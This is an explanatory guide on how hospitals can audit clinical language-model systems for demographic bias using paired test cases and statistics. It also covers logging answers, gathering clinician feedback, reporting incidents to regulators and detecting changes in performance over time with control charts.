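Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a need for an interpreter affects advice on starting an anticoagulant. It writes 200 cases of atrial fibrillation, each in two versions that are identical except that one adds "requires an interpreter". *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) built its pairs in this way, adding one phrase at a time and leaving the symptoms and vital signs alone. The hospital then tests each stage:

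1. **Compare the retrieved passages.** Check how many passages the two versions share, how old the passages are, which countries they come from and how many essential facts they cover.
2. **Compare the answers.** A clinician who cannot see which version is which marks whether the advice is the same and, if not, which version recommends less care.
3. **Give both versions the same passages and run all 200 pairs again.** If the difference remains, the model is responsible. If it disappears, the retriever probably caused it.

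To test a record system, staff can create pairs of fictional patients and change the name, pronouns and language field wherever they appear. If a product does not show the passages it retrieves, testers can still compare the citations, but they cannot do the third step properly.

Any added phrase can change what a search retrieves, so the first step needs a control, such as a version of the question that adds an irrelevant phrase like "is left-handed". In Ji and colleagues' tests, the demographic versions of a question shared about 61% to 76% of their combined documents, which for two lists of 15 passages means 11 to 13 in common. Without an irrelevant phrase for comparison, it is unclear how much of the change was due to demographics.

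Marking demographic fields "Not stated" can also change a model's output, so it is not a neutral control. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave GPT-5.4 the same 705 dental X-rays with race and sex marked "Not stated" and with those fields left out. The model's stated confidence differed for 369 of the X-rays.

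Testers can also state a patient's group or imply it with a name. A model may respond more cautiously to the word "Black" than to a name, so Young and Matthews tested both. They used at least two names for each group because an effect could be specific to one name.

### Reading the result

Suppose the advice changes in 18 of the 200 pairs. In 14 of them the patient who needs an interpreter gets less care, and in 4 the patient gets more. If the phrase had no effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The exact McNemar test therefore ignores the 182 unchanged pairs and treats the other 18 as coin tosses:

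p = 2 × P(4 or fewer heads in 18 tosses) = 2 × 4,048 ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.03

A split of 14 to 4 would be unusual by chance. The net shift is (14 − 4) ÷ 200, or 5 percentage points towards less care, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 9 points. The result is not robust, because a split of 13 to 5 would have given a p-value of 0.10.

Models also change their answers when the question stays the same. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran each of 16 unchanged cases ten times without retrieval, and the model's action differed in 8.7% of the comparisons between runs. The rate was 2.2% for escalation to intensive care and 17.9% for caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

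At 8.7%, asking the same 200 questions twice would produce about 17 changes, almost as many as the 18 in the example. A hospital that only counted changes would conclude that the interpreter phrase did nothing. Bellibatlu and colleagues show why this is a mistake. For a yes-or-no decision about one case,

expected rate of change = average random rate for the two versions + (shift in probability)²

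If the phrase lowers the chance of recommending an anticoagulant by 5 percentage points in every case, it adds only 0.05², or a quarter of a percentage point, to the rate at which recommendations differ between the two versions. The number of changed pairs barely rises, but more of them change away from the anticoagulant than toward it. The hospital should therefore rerun both versions unchanged to measure the random rate, report that rate beside the result, and base its test on the direction of the changes. Opposite effects in different kinds of cases can still cancel out, so the changed pairs are worth reading.

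More runs do not make up for too few cases. Young and Matthews's first study had six cases. Even if all six had moved the same way, a test counting each case once would have given a p-value of 2 ÷ 64, or 0.03, which is not significant after correction for the seven groups they compared. With a random rate near 9%, a study with 200 pairs has an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 6 points, and detecting a shift of 2 points takes roughly 1,800 pairs. Computing is cheap (3,120 short answers from GPT-4.1 mini cost Young and Matthews 66 cents), so the number of cases depends mainly on how much time clinicians have.

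### What tests of models without retrieval found

The best-known study is by Omar, Soffer and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients. UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were much more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The differences remained after correcting for multiple comparisons, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*.

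Paired tests can show that answers differ by income, as they did here, but not whether the rich patients had too many scans or the poor ones too few.

Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite pattern for mental health. In *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, they gave 12 models 100 dizziness cases in 34 versions, ten times each. The models recommended mental health referral less often for homeless patients (by 7.7 percentage points) and for Black transgender women (by 12.2 points) than for patients with no sociodemographic description. The symptom and the models differed from those in the first study, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. A hospital should therefore test for changes in both directions.

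Newer tests of narrower decisions found much less bias. Young and Matthews tested 17 models, including reasoning models, in 24 configurations on pain cases. None of their 1,386 comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On 50 cases written by a clinician, 237 of 238 differences in rated pain were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. The results for opioids are less reassuring, because the first study could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. Saravi and colleagues found systematic differences by race in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the shifts in treatment and prognosis were less than 6% of one step on a five-step scale.

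In both studies, the choice of model mattered far more than the description of the patient. For the same White male patients, the share of answers recommending the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93% across Young and Matthews's configurations.

A high rate of changed answers can be a misleading sign of bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) found that adding race and sex to exam questions changed 20.3% of 5,400 answers from six models. That rate is within the range of random change that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured in other models. The software that added these details also described patients as 45 years old if the question did not open with an age, even when the patient was a newborn, so some answers may have rightly changed because of the new age.

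The groups worth testing also depend on the country. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examined three Chinese models and found that insurance status was one of the main influences on their answers. One of them, Qwen, recommended transfer more often for uninsured patients and estimated that women needed less pain medication.

### Whether retrieval reduces bias

The most relevant test used OpenEvidence itself. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied Omar and colleagues' method to 100 emergency cases with 20 patient labels. OpenEvidence was consistent on triage, diagnostic tests and treatment, but not on mental health screening:

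| Patient label | Answers that recommended mental health screening |
|---|---|
| No label | 9% |
| Transgender | 22–24% |
| Black transgender woman | 47% |
| Homeless | 78–87% |

The pattern may arise because guidelines often specify triage and treatment but are less specific about whom to screen in an emergency department. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so some extra screening could be warranted. But a rise from 9% to about 80% for identical symptoms is hard to defend, and a mental health label can distract doctors from a physical cause. Outsiders cannot switch off OpenEvidence's retrieval, so the study doesn't show whether retrieval made the other decisions consistent or the underlying model would have been consistent without it.

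*Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* tested GPT-4o mini with and without retrieval on 300 pairs of exam questions that differed by gender and 300 that differed by ethnicity, and found that retrieval introduced no new gap between groups. Accuracy was 69% to 71% without retrieval and in the low to mid 70s with it. However, the statistical test did not use the pairing, so with 300 answers per group it had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about ten points and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Exam questions with one right answer also leave less room for bias than screening decisions do.

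Ji and colleagues found that, with one model, a retrieval system's accuracy differed by as much as 13 percentage points between demographic groups. But that model answered only 18.7% of the questions correctly, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the gap is weak evidence about how a usable system would perform across groups.

On this evidence, retrieval does not remove bias, and nobody has shown that retrieval generally increases it. A hospital can test its own system for bias with retrieval on and off, using both questions with a fixed answer and open decisions such as referral and screening.

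### Comparing error rates in live use

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of error rates between patient groups for a retrieval-augmented system in live use. The method is an ordinary expert audit with the results split by group, but it takes many more answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of answers needed in each group is about

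n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| Error rates in the two groups | Answers per group for one comparison | Answers per group if the hospital makes ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 4% and 8% | 550 | 930 |
| 4% and 6% | 1,860 | 3,150 |
| 4% and 5% | 6,740 | 11,430 |

The last column uses a stricter threshold (0.005 instead of 0.05) because more comparisons make a false alarm more likely. If a hospital makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that do not differ, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. The interpreter result has a p-value of 0.03, which would miss the threshold corrected for even two comparisons (0.05 divided by two, or 0.025). It makes sense to choose a few important comparisons in advance and treat any other difference as a lead to check in new data. The stricter threshold applies only to claims about groups, so staff should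 still investigate every severe error.

Small patient groups need deliberate sampling. If 5% of answers concern patients who need an interpreter, a random audit of 300 answers a month will include about 15, and reaching 550 such answers would take about three years. Reviewing equal numbers of answers from each group is much faster, though the hospital must then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

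Missing demographic data can hide a difference in error rates between patient groups. Suppose 600 audited answers concern patients from one ethnic group, but the records state ethnicity for only 400 of them. If 16 of those 400 answers (4%) and 20 of the other 200 (10%) contain errors, the true error rate is 6%, but the hospital sees 4%. The hospital should report "not recorded" as a separate group and ask patients for the missing information where it can. Guessing ethnicity from names puts some people in the wrong group, which usually makes a real difference look smaller. Bias is even harder to find in systems that search the medical literature, because a question about a drug may not mention a patient at all.

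A difference in error rates between patient groups needs an explanation before anyone calls it bias. Older patients, for example, have longer records, in which the retriever is more likely to miss something. Comparing groups on similar questions and records of similar length helps rule out such causes. An audit can also miss bias that is already in the record. If clinicians took a shorter history because no interpreter was available, a summary can match the notes and still omit what the patient would have said.

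### Remedies and their harms

Adding guidelines and studies that cover the missing patients can help correct a one-sided corpus, and Tu and colleagues recommend regular audits of the sources for this purpose. If the studies do not exist, forcing the retriever to balance its results will bring in weaker or less relevant passages, and irrelevant passages can make answers worse. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2025) describes an evaluation of fairness-focused retrievers on seven non-medical tasks, where there was generally a trade-off between fairness and quality. It would be safer to add relevant sources and have the system state when the evidence did not include patients like the one being treated.

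Source filters can remove the old kidney equation and other withdrawn guidance. But a filter that keeps only large trials or leading journals may remove the few small studies of pregnant women or rare populations. Before switching on a filter, the hospital should check which passages it would remove from the search results for each group's test questions.

Removing demographic details from the question is meant to keep the model from reacting to them, but the system cannot apply the apixaban criteria without the patient's age. Removal is also incomplete, since Bellibatlu and colleagues cite research that detected patients' race from redacted notes. A narrower approach would remove only details that clinicians have agreed are irrelevant to that type of question.

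*Artificial Intolerance* tried a similar approach with stigmatising language, asking models to rewrite the case in neutral terms while keeping all objective clinical information. Rewriting "drug-seeking" could remove a real history of opioid dependence, which affects dosing and the risk of overdose, so doctors should be able to see the original note.

Instructions to the model reduce bias somewhat. In Omar and colleagues' study, prompting reduced bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases, according to UCSF. *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* suggests that asking the model to reason step by step may reduce race and sex differences without affecting accuracy. Neither result comes from a retrieval system.

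Another option is to ask the question for several demographic versions of the patient and take the most common answer. In Ji and colleagues' test, this reduced the accuracy gap from 13 points to 7. They warn that this method can also hide real differences between groups. If a drug is dangerous in pregnancy, the answers for the non-pregnant versions of the patient could outnumber the answer for the pregnant one.

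Adding clinical detail may be the least harmful remedy. The differences in Tessler and colleagues' study shrank when the dizziness cases contained clearer diagnostic information. Detail also improved accuracy in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026). The share of emergencies that OpenEvidence rated as less urgent than they were fell from 25% to zero when the question included objective clinical data. However, adding detail takes the doctor's time, and some patients' records do not contain it.

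Clinician review is a weak safeguard against this kind of error because a doctor sees one answer about one patient and cannot tell whether the advice would have been different for someone else. Reviewers also have biases of their own. Young and Matthews cite a study of White medical students and residents in which half accepted myths about how Black and White bodies differ, and those who did gave lower ratings of a Black patient's pain. Reviewers can do more if the hospital shows them both answers from a paired test side by side. The hospital can also compare how often clinicians override the system for each group, to check whether their corrections are adding a difference that the system did not have.

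## Using feedback, logs and incident reports

Audits and comparisons between patient groups both depend on a record of what clinicians asked and what the system answered. Hospitals also need this record to investigate complaints, because a doctor who reports a wrong dose usually cannot tell whether the search or the model caused the error.

### What to log

Suppose the doctor follows the system's advice and prescribes apixaban 5 mg twice a day for the 82-year-old woman, and a pharmacist questions the dose the next day. Asking the system again may not explain the error. Someone may have copied her current weight into a newer note, or the vendor may have updated the model overnight. The investigator needs a log entry from the time of the answer:

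| What to log | Entry for this answer | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Event number, time and patient | 10:42 on 3 March, with her record number | Links the answer to her chart as it stood then |
| User's role | Clinic doctor | Shows which staff rely on such answers |
| Question and search settings | The doctor's exact words; notes from the past two years | Reveals whether a date limit excluded her weight |
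| Retrieved passages, in order, with their versions | The label's section on atrial fibrillation; a clinic letter giving 64 kg | Shows that the retriever missed the nursing note with 58 kg |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the retriever | The three version numbers | Identifies other answers from the same set-up |
| Answer and citations | "5 mg twice daily", citing the label and the letter | Preserves what the doctor saw |
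| Feedback | None | Shows whether the user raised a concern |
| Later correction | The pharmacist changed the dose to 2.5 mg | Supplies a confirmed error for future tests |

The hospital has to archive each version of a document or save the retrieved text itself, because a title alone does not identify the version. If the hospital replaces its anticoagulation protocol and keeps the same file name, a link in the log will open the new protocol, and an answer based on the old one will look inexplicable.

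For each saved prompt, Duke's logs record the response, citations, cost, response time and any feedback. The citations identify the passages an answer used, but an investigator also needs those the system retrieved but didn't use. ChatEHR's session logs record the data sources and date range the user selected, each question and answer, and any rating. Because ChatEHR loads everything in that range, the log comes close to identifying the source material, provided nobody has amended the notes since.

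The log also has to be trustworthy. According to Yeh and colleagues, Duke's security review found that outsiders could not independently verify Scout's audit logs, so the developers began sending prompts and responses to a separate hospital system.

### A common format

Noori, Boussina and colleagues (2025), in *A global log for medical AI*, propose a standard called MedLog. They modelled it on syslog, the protocol that computers and network devices use to send records of events to a central server. MedLog creates one record each time software calls a model, with nine fields:

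1. **Header:** the time, an event number and the MedLog version.
2. **Model:** the model and its version.
3. **User:** the person or program that made the call.
4. **Target:** usually the patient.
5. **Inputs:** the prompt and other data the model received.
6. **Internal artifacts:** retrieved passages, reasoning traces and similar material.
7. **Outputs:** what the clinician or patient saw.
8. **Outcomes:** what the clinician did and what happened to the patient, where known.
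9. **Feedback:** ratings and comments.

The software sends each record in parts. It sends the first part when the call begins, so even a failed call is recorded. Later messages use the event number to add an outcome or a correction to the record. A shared run number can link several calls, such as the rounds of search behind one Scout answer.

The MedLog proposal does not require retrieval-augmented products to record the passages they retrieve. Those passages belong in the sixth field, which is optional, and the smallest permitted record has only the header, model and outputs. A hospital that wants to investigate errors should make the sixth field compulsory in its contract.

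Noori and colleagues tested MedLog in four places, but only one pilot used a language model. That pilot, at UC San Diego, produced 3,766 records as the model answered questions about 60 patients' charts for a report on sepsis care. When the model answered the same question about the same patient repeatedly, its answers agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 86.4% when it had to identify an infection. Rerunning a question may therefore not reproduce an error, which is a good reason to save the answer as well as the inputs.

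In an intensive care unit in Bern, a conventional model for predicting circulatory failure gave lower risks as patients' last blood test became older. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01. A doctor could have mistaken the drop for improvement, when it came from missing data. Earlier offline tests had found only a minor effect because they excluded time points with missing measurements. A log that links outputs to outcomes might expose similar faults in a record system, but nobody has shown this yet. Noori and colleagues acknowledge that MedLog still needs to be demonstrated with generative and agentic systems.

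### Privacy and storage

A full log in effect duplicates parts of the patient record and also records what each clinician didn't know. Noori and colleagues recommend giving it the same legal and technical protection as the patient record, limiting access by role and replacing names with pseudonyms. They also suggest storing links to clinical data instead of the data itself. This reduces exposure, but the links must lead to archived versions, or an investigator will see the current chart instead of the chart as it was at the time.

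Removing names doesn't make a log anonymous. A question that mentions a patient's age, rare disease and recent operation may identify her to anyone who works in the same hospital. This limits what hospitals can pool, but they could share totals, or each run the same analysis on their own logs and share only the results.

MedLog could generate gigabytes to terabytes a day in one hospital. To save space, a hospital can keep full traces during pilots and after major updates, and at other times keep them only for a sample or for risky cases. As with selective review, this favours known problems. The EU AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but European data protection law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary for its purpose. A hospital could reasonably keep every full trace for a fixed period, then delete the details unless the answer belongs to tier 3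 or somebody has reported it.

Clinicians need to know who will read the log. Duke's users accept a user agreement under which the log is used for safety monitoring, quality improvement and product development. If managers also used it to judge individual doctors, some doctors would probably ask their questions on their own phones, where MedLog would not record them.

### How little feedback hospitals receive

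Most chat systems let users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unell, Fuentes and colleagues analysed these ratings in *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) for a record assistant at Stanford that appears to be ChatEHR. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions, or 1.6%. Shah and colleagues had earlier reported that about 5% of users give feedback. The two figures are compatible because the first is a share of interactions and the second is a share of users.

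Residents used the system often but seldom rated it, while registered nurses rated it much more often, so the raters were not typical users. After removing follow-up questions, incomplete records and security tests, Unell and colleagues had 878 ratings, including 189 from registered nurses and only 21 from residents. The small number from residents matters for safety because residents are still learning to recognize wrong answers.

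If 4% of the 74,729 answers contained a material error, about 3,000 answers would be affected. At a rating rate of 1.6%, users would have rated only 48 of them. If users noticed the error in 60% of those, the hospital would receive 29 relevant thumbs-downs. About a third of all ratings were negative, so those 29 would be mixed in with about 370 negative ratings given for other reasons. A severe error that affects one answer in 1,000 would appear in about 75 answers, and users would rate, on average, one of them.

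Feedback is much more complete when someone is assigned to give it. In MedLog's pilot in Ho Chi Minh City, where a model issued alerts about worsening tetanus, the researchers assigned a clinician to assess the alerts, and 1,105 of 3,406 records (32%) received an annotation. A hospital could ask a random sample of users whether anything in the answer was wrong or missing, and ask residents more often because they volunteer less feedback.

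### Dissatisfaction and error

A thumbs-down means the user was dissatisfied, for whatever reason. In Stanford's cardiology department, physicians rejected nine of the ten answers they rated, and nurse practitioners rejected one of 40. One physician complained of false information. Another wanted a one-line summary to mention the patient's pacemaker, earlier stents and admission for cardiogenic shock. Unell and colleagues suggest that physicians expected more specific detail, but the physicians may also have asked harder questions or checked the answers more carefully. Nobody compared the rated answers with the patients' charts.

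Across all departments, physicians rejected 33% of the answers they rated, while patient flow coordinators, who arrange beds and transfers, rejected 69%. The system may have been a poor fit for the coordinators' work.

Users can give a thumbs-up to a plausible error, such as a clear, well-cited recommendation of the wrong dose, because they don't notice it. Among rated ChatEHR answers that summarised a patient's history, 72.6% received a thumbs-up, but a separate check found two or more unsupported claims in half of all summaries. The two samples differ and many of the claims were probably harmless, but the approval rate doesn't measure accuracy.

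Arnett describes a similar split in a study by Busch and colleagues, who used a language model to simplify CT reports for people with cancer. Patients found the simplified reports easier to understand, but radiologists identified factual errors in 6% of cases and clinically relevant omissions in 7%.

Hospitals can learn more from each feedback click by offering separate buttons for "wrong", "something missing", "out of date" and "not useful". They can also compare the model's draft with the text the clinician signed, which doesn't depend on anyone volunteering feedback. However, many edits only change the style, and an error the clinician missed will be in both versions.

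### Predicting a thumbs-down

Unell and colleagues used the 878 ratings to predict, before the system writes an answer, whether the user will reject it. Their model is a logistic regression, a simple statistical method that here estimates the probability of rejection from an embedding of the question, the user's profession and department, and which of two language models will answer. They chose these inputs using the first 12 weeks of ratings, then tested the model on the following 19 weeks, predicting one week at a time and adding that week's ratings to the training data afterwards.

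They measured performance with AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen rejected question than to a randomly chosen accepted one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Question, profession, department and language model | 0.719 |
| The same without the question | 0.715 |
| Department only | 0.661 |
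| Profession only | 0.625 |
| Question only | 0.618 |

The full model performs moderately well (95% confidence interval 0.670 to 0.767), but the question itself adds almost nothing. The model has mostly learned which users tend to reject answers and which language model's answers they tend to reject.

Unell and colleagues suggest using a high threshold to withhold answers that users would probably reject, or a lower one to add a warning or run extra checks. Users had rejected the answers to 168 of the 427 rated questions in the test set (39%).

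| Threshold | Questions flagged | Rejections caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.833 | 25 (6%) | 22 (13%) | 88% |
| 0.565 | 135 (32%) | 80 (48%) | 59% |
| 0.365 | 263 (62%) | 138 (82%) | 52% |
| 0.102 | 415 (97%) | 167 (99%) | 40% |

The highest threshold looks accurate, but that estimate is based on 25 flags, and the threshold misses most rejections. The lowest threshold catches almost all rejections, but it flags almost every question, so a hospital might as well check everything. The middle settings could help a hospital decide where to use a resource-intensive check.

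None of these figures measures correctness. The model is not given the answer, and its training data include wrong answers that users liked and correct ones that they disliked. Using it to direct safety checks could even be harmful, because if one group of clinicians accepts answers uncritically, the model will rate their questions as low-risk and their answers will be checked less often. Before relying on the model, a hospital should have experts audit answers with high and low predicted risk to see whether material errors are more common in the high-risk group.

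### Finding uses nobody tested

Hospitals can also use logs to learn what people use a system for, which designers can't fully predict. To sort the questions users asked ChatEHR, Shah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite each one as a short task description. Software grouped similar descriptions into 1,000 clusters and merged those that were nearly the same, which left 849 medical tasks. Requests for summaries made up 30.3% of questions, and record review, such as looking for recent chemotherapy, made up 27.6%. MedHELM, a test framework, has a list of 121 medical tasks that clinicians validated. Only ten of the 20 most common ChatEHR tasks matched an entry on that list, so a hospital that relied on it would have overlooked the other ten.

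The labels are only roughly right. Two clinicians reviewed the medical task assigned to each of 100 random questions and agreed with an average of 73.5%. Two others reviewed the type of language task, such as summarising or answering a question, and agreed with an average of 69.5%. Some of the errors may come from the instructions to GPT-4.1, which include mislabelled worked examples. One labels a question about whether a patient's drugs cause dry mouth as a check for drug interactions, although the question is about a side effect. Another labels a request for a discharge summary with the number for text classification.

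More than a quarter of the labels are in doubt. The counts for common tasks are still useful estimates, but a rare category could consist mostly of mistakes. The task descriptions also leave out doses and other quantities, so the hospital should search the original questions for drug names to find people asking about apixaban doses.

Duke's logs contain uses that go well beyond finding and summarising information. One user asked Scout to determine a patient's level on the Emergency Severity Index, a US triage scale, from vital signs, notes and medications. Another asked for an overnight assessment and plan for a patient in intensive care. Both requests may be safe, but each needs an owner, a risk tier and a test before it becomes routine. A practical step would be to list new tasks every month and review those that could cause the most harm, even if few people use them.

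### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which the system harmed a patient or could have. In a near miss, somebody stops the error before it reaches the patient. Near misses are worth reporting because they usually reveal the same faults as harmful incidents and are more common.

| What happened | Type | Who should know |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor notices the old weight and prescribes 2.5 mg | Near miss | The system's clinical and technical owners, and the vendor |
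| The woman takes 5 mg for a week without bleeding | Incident without apparent harm | Also the hospital's patient safety team and the patient |
| She has a serious bleed | Harmful incident | Also outside safety bodies and the regulator, where their rules apply |

The reporter doesn't have to prove that the answer caused the bleed. Apixaban can cause bleeding even at the right dose, and the investigator is responsible for working out the cause. A useful report includes the event number, what the clinician did with the answer, what happened to the patient and how someone noticed the problem. If the hospital has no logs for a product, such as OpenEvidence on a doctor's phone, the clinician should save the question, answer, citations and time immediately, because the hospital can't recover them later.

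### Where reports go

Users should be able to report a problem easily from the screen where it appears. During Scout's trial, they reported problems through the application, by email or in a Microsoft Teams channel. These informal routes became too slow as use grew, so Duke replaced them with a structured form inside Scout that alerts the technical team. A technical team can trace a failed search, but it may not recognise a clinical danger or know that the patient came to harm. Any report of possible harm should therefore also go automatically to the patient safety team.

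The vendor needs to hear about faults in its corpus or model because they probably affect other hospitals too. A contract can require the vendor to acknowledge each report, explain the cause and warn other customers. Patient safety organisations, such as ECRI in the United States, can also connect cases from different hospitals. In England, staff can report cases through NHS England's Learn from Patient Safety Events service.

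Duties to report to regulators depend largely on whether the software is a medical device. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, US hospitals must report it to the manufacturer, and they must also report deaths to FDA. This duty does not cover software that meets the four exemption criteria, though clinicians can still report to FDA voluntarily. In the UK, the Yellow Card scheme accepts reports about medical devices, including software.

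The EU's AI Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authorities that supervise the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*). Serious incidents include malfunctions that lead "directly or indirectly" to outcomes such as death or serious harm to health. "Indirectly" is important here because a system's answers normally affect patients through a doctor's decisions. Deadlines range from two to 15 days, depending on the severity and type of incident (Jones Walker, 2025). A hospital that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider first.

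For medical devices, the Act limits this duty to breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already requires manufacturers to report deaths and serious harm. The developer of the underlying language model may have a separate duty, because providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025).

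The European Commission published that draft with a reporting template and expected the rules to apply from August 2026. The EU has since postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems, so providers should check which date now applies to their systems.

### Counting the reports

It is hard to say how many incidents involve language models. ECRI ranked misuse of AI chatbots as the top health technology hazard for 2026, but Arnett attributes the ranking largely to concern about unchecked answers and gives no incident count. Yeh and colleagues did not have a complete series of incidents for Scout, so Duke's experience doesn't provide a rate either.

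Many incidents involving an AI system are probably recorded under another category. If the woman bled after taking 5 mg, staff would probably record a prescribing error, and the form might not mention that the doctor had consulted a model. Hospitals could add a question to their existing forms asking whether an AI system contributed and, if so, which one. They should report the total number of these incidents alongside the number of answers the system gave, and expect the total to rise at first as staff learn to recognise such cases.

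## Detecting change over time and correcting faults

A system that passed its tests in March may work differently in June because the vendor has replaced the model, a colleague has edited a prompt, or a specialist society has withdrawn a guideline. Few hospitals seem prepared for this. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. The paper recommends testing separately for changes in the data and for worse performance. A new note template, for example, changes the data but may not make the answers worse.

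### Changes that should trigger a test

| Change | What could go wrong with the apixaban question | Test to run |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The model starts to misread "at least two of three criteria" | The whole reference set, on the old and new versions |
| Revised prompt | A request for shorter answers removes the drug interactions | The reference questions for that use, or for every use if the prompt is shared |
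| Updated or broken index | A rebuild leaves out nursing notes, including the one with her weight | A count of documents by type, then the retrieval measures |
| Withdrawn guideline | The system still quotes the old protocol | Questions whose correct answer has changed |
| Altered record format | Her weight moves to a new field that the system does not read | A fresh extraction of the same patients' data, compared with the old one |
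| New users | Residents ask vaguer questions than the cardiologists who tested the system | An expert audit of the new group's answers |
| New use | Nurses start asking when to stop apixaban before surgery | A full review, with an owner, a risk tier and a baseline test |

Two versions of a model can get the same total score on the reference set but make different errors. For example, both may answer 190 of 200 questions correctly, even though the new version has corrected eight old errors and introduced eight others. Experts should therefore read every answer that went from right to wrong and run those questions again, since some answers will have changed by chance. If one of the new errors is a dangerous dose, the hospital should keep the old version for that use. At ChatEHR's average of 16 cents a query, running 200 questions costs $32, so clinicians' grading time is the main expense.

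A model may still give outdated recommendations after a withdrawn guideline is removed from the corpus. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that answers from European cardiology guidelines. Its remaining errors included values the model had learned from an older guideline, even though the system had retrieved the current one. Software that compared the numbers and recommendation verbs in each claim with the retrieved text would have caught four of five such errors. After a guideline changes, testers should therefore check the answers for old values as well as the index for the old document.

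*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) advises hospitals to require vendors to flag version changes that could affect patient safety. A vendor may forget, so it is also sensible to run a few reference questions every night.

### How Stanford monitors fixed tasks

Stanford has a reference set for each of ChatEHR's automations (its fixed tasks) and reruns it whenever the underlying model changes. The results help the team decide which model should take over the task. Each entry in a set contains a patient identifier, the part of the record used, the prompt and an answer that clinicians have agreed on.

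The team also periodically re-extracts some patients' data and compares it with the original copy. Shah and colleagues use this to detect failed data retrieval and changes in how clinicians document care. Rerunning the questions on the saved records would reveal neither problem, because those records still contain the data missing from the new extraction. The comparison should allow for legitimate corrections to old notes.

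Stanford tracks three things separately:

- **System integrity** is whether the software runs properly. The team logs response times, data volumes and error codes, and reports few errors in more than 7,500 jobs.
- **Performance** is whether the output is right. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the suggestions from the automation that identifies patients for hospice care, and with 77.9% from one that identifies surgical patients who may need shared medical care.
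- **Impact** is whether the output changes anything. Of the patients whom users confirmed as suitable, 20% were referred to inpatient hospice care, and the shared-care service saw 50% of its confirmed candidates.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. A job that leaves out half the notes may finish without an error code, and a correct suggestion is no use if nobody acts on it. The performance figures appear to cover only patients the automations flagged, so they don't show how many suitable patients the automations missed.

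Clinicians' corrections are added to the reference sets, which keeps the sets current but makes scores harder to compare over time. If accuracy falls from 95% to 90% after the team adds 50 difficult cases, the system may not have changed. A hospital can avoid this confusion by reporting separate scores for the original and added cases.

Someone must also act on the measurements. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind Stanford's approach. Each monitoring plan states what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do, which can include retiring the system.

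### Control charts for live answers

A reference set covers only questions somebody has chosen. To find out whether live answers are getting worse, a hospital can plot its expert audits on a control chart, which helps separate a real change from ordinary variation. The simplest chart for error rates is the p-chart. If the usual error rate is p and reviewers check n answers a week, the upper limit is three standard errors above p:

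upper limit = p + 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With a usual rate of 5% and 200 answers a week, the limit is 0.05 + 3 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 200), or about 9.6%. The chart therefore signals when at least 20 of the 200 answers contain a material error. If the system has not changed, this happens by chance about once in seven years.

That caution makes the chart slow to detect a real rise in errors. If the true error rate rises to 8%, the chance of a signal in any one week is only about 18%. The average wait for a signal is between five and six weeks, and the chance of waiting more than eight weeks is 21%. In a hospital with 10,000 answers a month, the rise would add about 390 bad answers during the average wait.

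A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, responds sooner to small, lasting rises because it carries evidence forward from week to week. Reviewers add each week's bad answers to a running total, S, and subtract a fixed allowance. An allowance of 13 works here because it lies between the ten bad answers expected at a 5% error rate and the 16 expected at 8%. The total never falls below zero:

S this week = the larger of 0 and (S last week + bad answers − 13)

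The chart signals when S reaches 9. In this example, the error rate rises after the first week:

| Week | Bad answers out of 200 | p-chart (signals at 20) | CUSUM (signals at 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | No signal | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | No signal | 4 |
| 3 | 15 | No signal | 6 |
| 4 | 18 | No signal | 11, signal |

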